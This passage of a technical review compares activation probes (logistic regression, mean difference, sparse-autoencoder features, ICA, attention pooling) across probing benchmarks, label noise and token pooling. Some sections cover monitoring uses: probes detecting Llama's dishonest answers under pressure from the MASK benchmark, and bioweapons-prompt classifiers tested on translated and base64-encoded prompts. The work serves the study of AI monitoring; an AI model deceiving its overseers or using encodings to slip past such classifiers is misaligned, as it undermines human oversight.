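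Using labels to choose the feature is unlikely to have picked an unrelated one by chance. With 72 texts per class, a feature unrelated to the concept has an expected AUC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.05. The best of 16,000 such features would reach about 0.7 on the training texts, far too low to beat a feature that tracks the concept. A bigger danger is a feature that responds to GPT-4o-mini's style, because it could have an excellent training AUC and still fail on the hard negatives.

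A single feature is also the weakest kind of sparse-feature probe. In the 113-dataset survey, AUC kept rising with *k* on almost every dataset, so combining several features chosen with labels might have narrowed the gap here. For Gemma-2-2B, the SAEs were trained on the base model rather than the instruction-tuned one the team probed, which may have further reduced their performance slightly.

### Components that are far from Gaussian

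Neither comparison shows whether SAE features are particularly good inputs for a probe that uses only a few. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared SAE features with two much simpler alternatives, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA).

ICA starts like PCA, by centring and whitening the activations, here over all of them together rather than within each class. It then rotates the coordinates to make the distribution along each one as far from Gaussian as possible. The idea is that an interpretable direction responds strongly to a few tokens and hardly at all to the rest, which makes its distribution very non-Gaussian. A random direction mixes many such signals, so its distribution is closer to Gaussian.

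Liu and Han fitted ICA to a million activations per layer, after scaling each activation to length 1 so that a few very large ones would not dominate. ICA gives at most *d* components, whereas an SAE can have many times *d* features. ICA also takes much less compute to fit; Liu and Han cite a figure of over 20% of GPT-3's training compute for the Gemma Scope SAEs.

For the comparison, Liu and Han used the sparse-probing test in SAEBench, a suite of benchmarks for SAEs. The test averages each feature over all the tokens in a text, selects the *k* features whose averages differ most between the classes, and fits a linear probe to them. ICA and PCA components can be negative, so Liu and Han split each into a positive and a negative half, either of which the test could select. They averaged test accuracy over eight datasets and two layers for each of three models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and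 Qwen 3.5 2B Base.

In all three models, ICA was competitive with the public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. It also beat ITDA, another way to build a dictionary with little training. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it beat small Matryoshka SAEs. A few hundred or thousand linear directions did about as well as a large trained dictionary, which counts against the idea that such a dictionary is what makes sparse probing work.

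Liu and Han conclude that non-Gaussianity is a better sign of a useful direction than high variance, which means that ICA's advantage comes from its rotation. But the selection rule could also explain the advantage, because it depends on the scale of the features, as in the four-feature example in the last section. Whitening gives all ICA components the same variance on the data used to fit them. If the PCA scores kept their original scale, the rule would favour high-variance components even when lower-variance ones separated the classes better. Whitened PCA, which applies the same scaling without the rotation, would show how much of the advantage comes from the scaling and how much from the rotation.

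The comparison ranks sets of coordinates for sparse probes. It also has no logistic probe on the full activation and no mean-difference probe, so it doesn't show that any of these sets is better than using no special coordinates.

### Why the winners differ

The three comparisons differ in almost every respect that could affect a ranking:

| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Liu and Han |
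|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | Yes | Yes, trained on single tokens | No |
| Mean-difference probe | No | Yes | No |
| SAE features per probe | 16 or 128 | 1 | Several values of *k* |
| What "PCA" means | Logistic regression on up to 100 components | First component of the positives | *k* components chosen with labels |
| Source of labels | Existing datasets | Texts written by GPT-4o-mini and Gemma | Existing datasets |
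| Tokens read | Last | All, then pooled | All, averaged |
| Best result | Logistic probe | Mean difference, by 0.002 | ICA and SAEs about level |

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two larger benchmarks arises because they included different methods. The survey of 113 datasets did not include the mean difference, so logistic regression could not have lost to it there. In the 500-concept benchmark, which included both, the two methods tied.

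The two benchmarks share one comparison, between a logistic probe and a sparse-feature probe chosen with labels, and the logistic probe scored higher in both. It led by 0.023 on average in the 500-concept benchmark and by 0.015 on the 46 datasets with published scores. As expected, the gap was smaller on the 46 datasets, where the sparse-feature probes used 128 features instead of one.

The labels probably matter too. Wu and colleagues note that descriptions of SAE features lean towards single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, so concepts taken from those descriptions tend to be narrow. The 113 datasets include tasks such as logical entailment, which a classifier can't solve by looking for particular words. It may need to combine many weak signals, and logistic regression can weight them to suit the task, while the mean difference can't.

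The choice of token affects the probe families differently. An SAE feature for a particular phrase may be active only where the phrase occurs, so a sparse-feature probe that reads only the last token can miss it. The survey also includes tests of pooled probes, which read all the tokens.

Finally, logistic regression had more data and more careful tuning in the survey, with up to 1,024 independent texts and a separate penalty chosen by validation for each dataset. In the 500-concept benchmark it had 144 texts per concept, and the team tuned its settings on ten concepts and then applied them to all 500. A penalty that suits most concepts can be badly wrong for some, which is not a risk for the mean difference because it has no penalty.

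### Layers, tuning and test data

A fair comparison gives each method the same chance to do well, and using the same activations for every method doesn't guarantee this. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues chose layer 20 because the ordinary probes did best there, then used it for the sparse-feature probes too. If sparse-feature probes work better at another layer, the comparison would not show it.

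The choice of layer can reverse a ranking. In Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference beat the linear probe by 0.022 at layer 20 and lost to it by 0.021 at layer 31. Results from only one of these layers would have shown a clear winner. To compare methods as someone would use them, researchers should choose a layer for each method using validation data. They should keep the layer fixed if they want to learn how much information it holds, but the result then applies only to that layer.

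It is hard to tune all the methods equally because they have different numbers of hyperparameters. The mean difference has none once the layer and pooling are fixed. For the linear probe on Gemma-2-2B, Wu and colleagues list three batch sizes, four learning rates, four weight decay strengths and four training lengths, or 192 combinations. Trying ten configurations of every method, as in the 113-dataset survey, is simple and transparent. But ten configurations, though enough to cover a logistic probe's single penalty well, cover XGBoost's eight or so hyperparameters thinly, so the survey's results may understate XGBoost's performance.

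Choices made before the main experiment also count as tuning. On the 46 datasets, the paper tests sparse-feature probes built on two SAEs, one with an L0 of 68 and the other with an L0 of 408. They trailed the logistic probe by an average of 0.026 with the first SAE and 0.015 with the second. A study using only the sparser SAE would therefore have found a deficit about 70% larger than one using only the other.

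The survey used the better SAEs, but selected them partly by their test scores. This leak favoured the sparse-feature probes, which still lost, so it makes the negative result more convincing. The same leak would be a serious problem in a study where SAEs won.

In the 500-concept benchmark, the ten concepts used for tuning overlap with the 500 used for the final scores. If tuning inflated the AUC on those ten by 0.05, the average over all 500 would rise by 0.001, half of the 0.002 gap between the top two methods. This would have favoured the linear probe over the mean difference, so the true gap might be slightly larger, though still too small to matter much.

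### A paired comparison

The following illustrative calculation tests whether an average lead of 0.015 over 46 datasets is larger than the noise. It uses the published AUCs, but Kantamneni and colleagues don't report it.

The logistic probe has an average AUC of 0.934, and the sparse-feature probe with *k* = 128 has 0.919. AUCs range from below 0.6 to 1.000, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 for the logistic probe and 0.11 for the sparse-feature probe. If we treated the two sets of scores as unrelated, the standard error of the gap would be √((0.10² + 0.11²)/46) ≈ 0.022. This is larger than the gap of 0.015, which would suggest that the gap is noise.

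But most of that variation comes from some datasets being harder than others, and a hard dataset is hard for both probes. A paired comparison removes it by subtracting first. For each dataset *i*, let

*D*ᵢ = AUC of the logistic probe − AUC of the sparse-feature probe.

For headlines about Iran, the difference is 0.991 − 0.947 = 0.044, and for commonsense statements it is 0.695 − 0.708 = −0.013. The 46 differences have a mean of 0.0154 and a standard deviation of 0.0183. The standard error is 0.0183/√46 = 0.0027, about an eighth of the unpaired figure, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean difference is 0.010 to 0.021.

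Regardless of margin, the logistic probe won on 36 datasets, lost on one and tied on nine. A record of 36 to 1 would be extremely unlikely if the two probes were equally good.

Both calculations treat the datasets as independent, but they aren't. Of the 113, 53 come from two earlier papers, and in 21 of those the label is whether a particular phrase, such as "living room" or "credit card", is present. A method that suits phrases gets credit for it 21 times. A simple remedy is to average the differences within each source and then treat the sources as the units. The 46 datasets come from 21 sources, and the average gap becomes 0.018, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.027. The interval is wider, as it should be, but the logistic probe is still clearly ahead.

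By the same arithmetic, if the differences between two probes have a standard deviation of 0.018 across datasets, a survey needs about 105 independent datasets for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.005, and about 650 for a gap of 0.002. The difference between two similar probes would probably vary less from dataset to dataset, which would lower these numbers. Even so, a comparison on five or ten datasets has little chance of distinguishing logistic regression from the mean difference if the true gap is a few thousandths.

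## Few, unbalanced or wrong labels

In the survey of 113 datasets, each probe had up to 1,024 balanced examples with unaltered labels. Kantamneni and colleagues expected sparse-feature probes to help most in worse conditions, so they also compared the probes with few examples, unbalanced classes and flipped labels.

### Three kinds of damage

| Damage | Range | Test set | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
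| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 examples, in 20 steps | Unchanged | Quiver test |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive, in 19 steps | Same balance as in training | Quiver test |
| Flipped labels | 0% to 50% flipped, in 11 steps | Correct labels | Logistic probe against one sparse-feature probe |

Sparse-feature probes gave no average gain at any setting, and the result was the same on Llama-3.1-8B. They were selected on validation data for up to 40 of the 113 datasets in each quiver test, but the average test AUC did not improve.

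Many of these picks came at the smallest sample sizes, where they mean little. With two or three examples, the team had nothing to hold out, so they scored each method on its own training data. Almost any method can rank one positive above one negative, so almost every method had an AUC of 1. From 4 to 12 examples, they held out two at a time, and several methods could still easily get a perfect score. Ties went to the sparse-feature probe, so its number of picks at these sizes partly reflects the tie-breaking rule.

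The average test AUC is still informative, because the tie-break selected sparse-feature probes whenever validation couldn't distinguish the methods. If these probes needed fewer labels than ordinary probes, the average should have risen in those cases, but it didn't.

Validation also picked sparse-feature probes more often when the classes were very unbalanced, possibly because validation scores are noisier there. If 5% of 1,024 examples are positive and a fifth of all examples are used for validation, the validation set has about ten positives. An AUC of 0.9 then has a standard error of about 0.05, compared with 0.02 for balanced classes. The quiver held six sparse-feature probes (three SAE widths and two values of *k*) and five ordinary methods, so a purely random choice would be a sparse-feature probe about six times in eleven.

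The team dropped the quiver test for flipped labels because the validation labels were wrong too. Instead, they compared logistic regression directly with a probe on 128 features from the SAE of width 16,000. The sparse-feature probe had the higher test AUC on many datasets but did worse on average.

Random flips make validation noisier, but they don't bias it towards the worse probe. If a probe's true AUC is *A* and a share ρ of the labels flips in balanced data, its expected AUC on the flipped labels is

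ρ + (1 − 2ρ)*A*.

The better probe therefore still scores higher on average. But with 30% of the labels flipped, a true AUC gap of 0.02 shrinks to 0.008. An AUC measured on 205 examples has a standard error of about 0.04, so choosing between two good probes on such data is close to guessing.

### A claim the team revised

In an earlier post on about 60 datasets, the same team reported that sparse-feature probes were more robust to wrong labels than logistic regression. With 30% of labels flipped, the sparse-feature probes did better on more than 40% of the datasets. At higher rates, they did better on more than 60%, and by larger margins.

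The team explains why they changed their minds in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. They had been excited about wins on some very noisy datasets, but they had found those wins by taking the highest test AUC among the methods. When they chose by validation AUC instead, they couldn't reliably tell which method would do better, and they concluded that the wins were probably due to chance.

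This probably doesn't explain the whole reversal on flipped labels, because both versions compared a sparse-feature probe directly with logistic regression there. The probe also changed. The post used an L2 penalty and 100 features from a million-feature SAE, which the team had picked by its test results. The paper used an L1 penalty and 128 features from a much narrower SAE, and it covered nearly twice as many datasets.

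Counting wins was also misleading. When 50% of the labels are flipped, they contain no information, so each probe should win about half the time, and the margins can be large because both directions are random. A win rate that rises towards 50% may therefore only mean that both probes are failing. With 60 datasets, a win rate of 60% is only about one and a half standard errors above 50%.

A reader commenting on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* doubted that even an ideal SAE, with no reconstruction error and a clear meaning for every feature, would do well in this evaluation. This seems to me a fair limit on the result, which is evidence against using current SAEs for probing with poor labels but much weaker evidence against using them to study how a model works.

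### Random flips and the mean difference

Neither version tested a plain mean-difference probe, although theory gives a reason to expect it to cope well with random flips. Suppose that the classes are balanced and each label flips with probability ρ, regardless of the text. Among the texts labelled positive, a share 1 − ρ really are positive and a share ρ are negative. The expected class averages are then

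- labelled positive: (1 − ρ)μ₁ + ρμ₀
- labelled negative: ρμ₁ + (1 − ρ)μ₀

and subtracting gives

(1 − 2ρ)(μ₁ − μ₀) = (1 − 2ρ)Δμ.

With 30% of the labels flipped, the mean difference shrinks to 0.4 of its length but still points the same way. AUC depends only on direction, so with unlimited data it wouldn't change.

The direction also stays the same if the classes are unbalanced, or if positives flip more often than negatives, because both averages still lie on the line between μ₀ and μ₁. But the length can shrink much more. With 5% positives and 30% flips, 89% of the texts labelled positive are really negative, and only 9% of the length remains.

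van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, found the loss function that goes with this result. With *z* = +1 for a positive label and −1 for a negative one, their "unhinged" loss for a text with score *s* is

1 − *zs*.

Minimising its average plus an L2 penalty makes *w* a multiple of the average of *zx*, which is a multiple of Δμ when the classes are balanced. The losses for the two possible labels, 1 − *s* and 1 + *s*, always sum to 2. If the label flips with probability ρ, the expected loss is therefore

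(1 − ρ)(1 − *zs*) + ρ(1 + *zs*) = (1 − 2ρ)(1 − *zs*) + 2ρ.

This is the original loss, rescaled and shifted by a constant, so the same *w* minimises it. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that no other convex loss has this property in the strong sense they define, apart from rescaled and shifted versions of the same loss.

Logistic loss lacks this robustness to random label flips. Long and Servedio constructed data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but on which logistic regression does no better than guessing if labels are randomly flipped at any rate. The same happens with the hinge loss of support vector machines. Van Rooyen and colleagues, who build on this result, trained on 800 points from a version of the example with 40% of labels flipped. The hinge loss had an average error of 42%, and the unhinged loss had none. But this is a worst case, and it requires a classifier without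 the constant *b*. Most probes include *b*, which makes the example trivial.

A logistic probe weights each text by its error on that text, so one it classifies confidently and correctly normally has little influence. If that text is mislabeled, the error is close to its maximum, so wrong labels affect the direction most. With fewer texts than dimensions and a weak regularization penalty, the probe can fit every label, including the wrong ones. In a mean difference, a mislabeled text counts no more than a correctly labeled one.

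Van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that a strong L2 penalty removes most of this disadvantage, because it turns the logistic direction towards the mean difference. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a wide range of L2 penalties, so their logistic probe could resist wrong labels if validation picked a strong one. Their sparse-feature probes used an L1 penalty, which Long and Servedio showed does not give the same protection.

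With unlimited data, randomly flipping labels also leaves the discriminant direction unchanged. Flipping labels doesn't change the activations, so the covariance of all the activations together stays the same, and the mean difference shrinks without changing direction. Correcting for correlations therefore doesn't make a probe fragile to random flips, provided there are enough texts to estimate the correction.

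### Why flips still cost data

Flipped labels shorten the mean difference but not its sampling error, which makes the difference harder to find. If a fraction ρ of the labels are flipped, the ratio of signal to sampling error is the same as with (1 − 2ρ)² times as many correctly labelled texts. With 30% flipped, this factor is 0.16, so 1,000 texts are equivalent to about 160 correctly labelled ones.

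The earlier example has 4,096 uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, a true Δμ of length 4 and 512 texts per class. With correct labels, the estimated direction has an AUC of about 0.98. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers the AUC to about 0.85. Using ten times as many texts, with 30% of the labels still flipped, would raise it to about 0.99.

More data doesn't help if the label errors depend on the text. Suppose the first of two coordinates encodes the concept and the second encodes style, with 1 for formal and −1 for informal. Positives lie at (1, 1) and (1, −1), negatives lie at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and all four groups are the same size. The true mean difference is (2, 0). If annotators label 60% of the informal positives as negative and everything else correctly, 15% of all labels are wrong. The mean difference becomes about (1.54, 0.66), which is 23° away from the correct direction,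 so the probe partly detects formality. A larger sample with the same pattern of errors would only give a more precise estimate of this wrong direction.

People often mislabel some texts more than others. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that BERT, an older language model, withstood artificial label noise but did substantially worse under realistic noise that depended on the input. The 2022 work trained the model itself instead of a probe, so it is only indirect evidence that tests with randomly flipped labels underestimate the harm from real annotation errors.

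### Wrong labels in a grammar dataset

Kantamneni and colleagues also found what look like natural label errors in CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labeled by whether they are grammatical. One feature in their widest SAE seemed to respond to ungrammatical text and had a test AUC of 0.76. Some of the sentences that activated it most strongly, such as "He will can go", were plainly ungrammatical but labeled "grammatical".

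To check the labels, the team had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B label 1,000 random sentences and took the majority vote, which differed from CoLA's label on 25% of them. They fitted the single feature, a sparse-feature probe with *k* = 128 and logistic regression to the original labels, then tested all three against the vote. The three were about equally accurate over all the held-out sentences. On the sentences where the vote and CoLA disagreed, the single feature was the most accurate, followed by the 128-feature probe, and logistic regression was much less accurate than either.

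This looks like the advantage the earlier post claimed, and part of it is probably real, because a classifier with one feature has very little capacity to fit the annotators' mistakes. But the disputed sentences are a strange test set, because a classifier that reproduced CoLA's labels perfectly would get every one wrong, while random guessing would get about half right.

The equal overall accuracies also mean that the single feature lost as much on the other sentences as it gained on the disputed ones. Suppose two classifiers each agree with the vote on 75% of all sentences. If one gets none of the disputed quarter right, it must get all the rest right, while one that gets 40% of the disputed quarter right gets only 87% of the rest. Someone labelling new sentences would have no reason to prefer either.

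The vote may also be wrong. In CoLA's own check, native speakers disagreed with 13% of the labels, about half as many as the vote did, and the team's earlier post says that the models' judgments depended on the prompt. The SAE feature also comes from a language model, so it may share some of the judges' mistakes. Logistic regression also found suspicious labels. Of the five sentences labeled grammatical that it most confidently marked as ungrammatical, most were ungrammatical, and one was also in the SAE feature's top five.

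### A handful of positives

When Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on scarce data, both classes usually had few examples. Someone monitoring a model for rare misbehaviour may instead have three examples of it and thousands of harmless ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether to use all the harmless examples or only as many as there are examples of misbehaviour.

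They used probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations to detect spam emails, with 1,750 negatives available, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect its dishonest answers, with 340 negatives. The answers came from MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Test sets were balanced, and the results below are averages over the five probes with the highest AUC.

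| Gain from using many negatives | AUC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, 1–10 positives | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Honesty, 1–10 positives | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Spam, 50–150 positives | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty, 50–150 positives | +0.007 | +0.041 |

Extra negatives make the mean-difference estimate more accurate, but only up to a limit. If the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1, the error in the estimated Δμ has an expected squared length of *d*/*n*₁ + *d*/*n*₀, where *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of positives and negatives. Five of each gives 0.4*d*. Five positives and 1,750 negatives give just over 0.2*d*, about the same as ten of each. Starting from equal numbers, even unlimited extra negatives reduce this error no more than doubling both classes would. A logistic probe can gain more because it can also learn from the negatives how ordinary texts vary.

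The gains didn't clearly carry over to spam text messages. For probes trained on 1 to 10 positive emails, the extra negatives raised AUC on text messages by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. With 50 to 150 positives, they lowered both.

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested 13 probes: linear, sparse-feature and centroid probes with four pooling rules each, plus an attention probe. An appendix plots each probe, but the text gives few numbers, so the study is better evidence about how to build a training set than about which probe family to use. They note that attention probes had lower AUCs with many negatives but often had high recall when trained on balanced data.

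The centroid probe is not the mean-difference probe, although it also starts from the two class averages. Its score is

cos(*x*, μ₁) − cos(*x*, μ₀),

the difference between the activation's cosine similarities to the two averages. This ignores the averages' lengths. If μ₁ = (4, 2) and μ₀ = (2, 1), they point the same way, so every text gets a score of zero, while the mean-difference direction is (2, 1) and may separate the classes well. Tyagi and Heimersheim leave the mean-difference and discriminant probes for future work.

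They also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam emails from the few real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUC of the five best probes by 0.026 on average, roughly as much as doubling the real examples. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance fell on average, especially with very few real emails. Sparse-feature probes kept improving at these ratios, while linear probes levelled off and centroid probes got much worse. A centroid weights every email equally, so at twenty times the original number, 95% of its weight comes from synthetic emails, some of which were very similar to one another.

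## Token pooling, readability and the case for sparse features

Sparse-feature probes did worse on average than logistic probes in the 113-dataset survey, even when labels were scarce or wrong. But several teams have reported wins for sparse-feature probes on questions about bioweapons, toxic comments and personal data in customers' messages. Most of these winning probes used every token, whereas the survey's main results used only the last token.

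### Taking the maximum over tokens

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and a model represents a concept along (1, −1) and something unrelated along (1, 1). An SAE that has learned both directions gives the strength of each. Here are two texts of three tokens, with the concept present only at the second token of the positive text:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
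| Positive text, features | (0, 4) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | (3, 4) |
| Negative text, features | (0, 4) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (0, 4) |
| Positive text, raw coordinates | (4, 4) | (3, −3) | (1, 1) | (4, 4) |
| Negative text, raw coordinates | (4, 4) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (4, 4) |

A sparse feature is zero on most tokens, so taking its maximum over a text's tokens keeps the high value that marks the concept. A raw coordinate mixes many features on every token, and its maximum usually comes from a feature unrelated to the label. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate can therefore give the same vector to a text that contains the concept and one that doesn't, and no classifier could then tell them apart.

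Averaging the raw activations would work here, because the score (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 averages 1 on the positive text and 0 on the negative one. But the signal shrinks as the text gets longer. One such token among 300 would give an average of only 0.01.

A dense probe, which reads raw activations, can also score each token and then take the maximum, as McKenzie and colleagues did. With weights (½, −½), the positive text's tokens score 0, 3 and 0, so the maximum is 3, the same as for the sparse feature. Taking the maximum before projecting onto a useful direction causes the damage.

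Attention pooling goes further and learns which tokens to use. Kantamneni and colleagues trained dense probes of the form

*s* = Σₜ *a*ₜ (*v* · *x*ₜ),  *a*ₜ = e^(*q* · *x*ₜ) / Σᵤ e^(*q* · *x*ᵤ).

Here *x*ₜ is the activation at token *t*, *v* gives each token's score and *q* determines each token's weight. Both *v* and *q* are lists of *d* numbers, so the probe has about twice as many parameters as a linear one. With *q* = (1, −1) and *v* = (½, −½), the second token of the positive text gets 99.5% of the weight. The positive text then scores 2.99 and the negative text scores 0. If *q* is zero, the rule is the mean, and if *q* is a very large multiple of *v*, the result approaches the maximum token score.

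Taking the maximum over tokens isn't always best for sparse features either. *Latent Terms* (2026), which uses SAE features to index documents for search, found that summing each feature over tokens was slightly but consistently better. It suggests that the maximum discards evidence from weaker, repeated activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) found the mean slightly better than the maximum on 35 classification tasks.

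### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

The claim that pooled sparse features make better classifiers goes back to *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic published in October 2024. They asked readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. They trained on synthetic prompts and tested on several other synthetic datasets and one they call "human". They used an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and included extra biology text in the SAEs' training data. The classifiers on raw activations used either the last token or the maximum of each coordinate across tokens, and the maximum rule fails in the example above.

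With the maximum over tokens, features did about as well as raw activations or slightly better on the synthetic datasets. On the human dataset the order changed, with the last token doing better than the maximum and, for Sonnet, raw activations doing slightly better than features. This may have happened because taking the maximum gave the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt, which let it fit more quirks of the synthetic data.

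The feature classifier's clearest advantage was on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or written in encodings such as base64, where it had an AUC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the classifier trained on raw activations. The gap is sizeable, but it comes from one synthetic dataset and an SAE trained mostly on biology text. Bricken and colleagues suggested that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier, but didn't try it.

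### Counting features as on or off

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a broader advantage for sparse features. They used public SAEs for three Gemma 2 models on tasks including detecting toxic comments in five languages, jailbreaks and unsafe instructions. They summed each feature's activations over all tokens, set sums above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and fitted logistic regression to all the features. They compared this with a probe on the last token's raw activation and a classifier on weighted word counts.

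Their main measure was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the classes. In the multilingual toxicity task, they report 0.85 to 0.90 for the binarised features and 0.80 to 0.85 for raw activations as the amount of training data varied. This advantage almost disappears in an appendix that breaks the task down by model, layer and whether the texts had been translated into English. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, for example, the scores on the original texts are 0.794 and 0.792. Of the twelve comparisons, features score higher in seven, raw activations score higher in four and one is a tie. Both methods average 0.769.

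The larger gain therefore seems to depend on which settings one pairs. Gallifant and colleagues also report that the full feature set had the highest peak scores, while a few features selected by mean difference scored better on average. No dense baseline used more than one token, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of SAE features from the benefit of reading the whole text.

Kantamneni and colleagues also binarised features at the same threshold of 1 in their own pooled experiment, and it made the probes worse. However, they applied the threshold to each feature's maximum across tokens instead of its sum. A feature with a value of 0.4 on three tokens has a sum of 1.2, which counts as on, but a maximum of 0.4, which counts as off. Their experiment therefore isn't a replication, but it suggests that binarising isn't a reliable improvement by itself.

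### Asking the model first

OpenAI researchers confirmed the pooled advantage on a much larger model. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, used activations from a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with 512,000 features. They had three sources of data:

- 2,610 passages that experts had labelled for categories such as harassment and violence
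- 10,000 of GPT-4o's correct and incorrect answers to factual questions
- about 10,000 film reviews, labelled positive or negative

The sparse-feature probes used each feature's maximum over the tokens and kept up to about 1,000 features, chosen by mean difference. They generally beat a logistic probe applied to the last token. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate over the tokens made the dense probe worse, as expected from the toy example.

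The benefit may come mostly from projecting each token onto many learned directions before pooling, rather than from sparsity. Tillman and Mossing also took the maximum of the SAE's projections before applying the function that sets most of them to zero, and the probes did about as well. A dense probe can also project tokens before pooling.

Film reviews were the exception, because there the pooled sparse-feature probe did worse than last-token probes when labels were few. Tillman and Mossing think most of the information about sentiment is already in the last token, so the other tokens mainly add noise. A sparse-feature probe on the last token alone did better than the pooled one, which supports this.

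A different method gave the more practical result. It adds a question after each passage, such as whether the passage contains violence, tells the model to answer "Yes" or "No", and trains an ordinary logistic probe on the last token of this longer prompt. With few labels, this helped more than SAE features did, and with many labels the two methods performed about equally well. Combining them brought little further gain.

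The question probably makes the model gather the relevant information at the last token, so the probe no longer has to search for it. Adding the question takes extra compute because the model has to process the passage again in a new format. After that, each additional category needs only a short question at the end. An SAE doesn't need this second pass, but someone has to train it first, and Tillman and Mossing used 136 billion tokens for the first stage alone.

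Prompted probes also carried over better to new kinds of text. When probes were trained on English passages and tested on other languages, those using pooled sparse features generalised worse than the plain last-token probe. Anthropic found the opposite on translated prompts. The difference could come from the SAEs, since Tillman and Mossing didn't train theirs on extra text about the task.

The comparison didn't include an attention-pooled dense probe. The recommendation to use SAE probes when there is no compute for a second pass is therefore based on SAE probes beating a dense probe that reads one token or pools badly.

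### What happens when the dense probe can pool too

Kantamneni and colleagues tested how token pooling affects the comparison between sparse-feature and dense probes on the 46 datasets with published scores, using 128 features per sparse-feature probe. When both probes used only the last token, the sparse-feature probe won on one dataset (2.2%). When it could take the maximum over tokens but the dense probe still used only the last one, it won on nine (19.6%). When both probes could use either the last token or a pooled version, chosen by validation, with attention pooling for the dense probe, the sparse-feature probe won on four (8.7%).

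More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from giving the pooling to one side only. The individual AUCs add something that win rates hide:

| What the probe has to detect | Dense, last token | Sparse, last token | Sparse, pooled | Dense, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful tweets | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Happy tweets | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
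| Medical texts on digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Correct answers about everyday physics | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
| Average of 46 datasets | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

The "Sparse, pooled" column shows whichever of the mean and the maximum had the higher test AUC on each dataset, which biases its scores upward. Its average is still only 0.005 above the last-token version's and below the plain logistic probe's. Pooling helps a lot on tweets, where any word can reveal the mood, but hurts on physics questions, where the answer depends on the whole sentence.

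The attention probe has the best average, but it isn't a safe default. With scores rounded to three decimal places, it beats the last-token logistic probe on 18 of the 46 datasets, loses on 21 and ties on seven. Its average is higher because its gains are larger than its losses. Someone with enough labels should try both and use the one that does better on validation data.

This doesn't settle every disagreement with Gallifant and colleagues. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, warns against attributing the different results to pooling alone, because the studies also differ in their features, classifiers and baselines. A matched study would use the same model, layer, data splits and tuning budget throughout, and vary only the pooling and feature selection methods.

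A newer experiment comes close to this on one task. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) trained three kinds of neural network to label the topics of a text, all of which read sequences of tokens, on SAE features and on raw activations from two Gemma 3 models. Raw activations were the best input in two of the six cases and within 0.3 percentage points of the best in three more. In the sixth they trailed by 0.6 points. What the SAE offered was a smaller detector, with 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters against 7.6 to 20.7 million for raw activations from the 4B model. (The SAE's own parameters aren't in that count.)

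### Personal data at Rakuten

Pooling can't explain why one probe beats another on a task that labels each token separately. In Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), the task is to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to a Japanese company's AI agents. The report is by the vendor, whose customer went on to deploy the system.

To protect customers, the team trained only on synthetic messages and tested on real ones, in English and Japanese. A separate Llama-3.1-8B processed each message, and the probe classified every token from its activations. Goodfire compared the sparse-feature probe with probes on raw activations, attention probes on sparse features or raw activations, and DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task.

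On real messages, the sparse-feature probe had higher recall than the raw and attention probes. It tied with DeBERTa when a prediction had to match the exact boundaries of a name or address, but lost to it when covering half the tokens was enough. Goodfire also advertises an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same Llama model. It advertises costs 10 to 500 times lower than using large models as judges, but raw probes offer the same saving.

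The type of classifier may have favoured SAE features. Goodfire tried logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost, then used a random forest for SAE features and XGBoost for raw activations. Both are built from decision trees, which normally split on one coordinate at a time. In the toy example, one split on the concept feature separates the tokens, while a tree on raw coordinates needs many splits to approximate the line *x*₁ = *x*₂. Bricken and colleagues also found that SAE features beat raw activations as inputs to decision trees, though logistic regression did better than the trees.

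Goodfire says it picked the best classifier for each input. If it judged this on synthetic messages, logistic regression on raw activations might still have generalized better to real ones. In tests on data like the training data, the sparse-feature probe did better on Japanese and mixed-language text but not on English alone, and most earlier comparisons used English.

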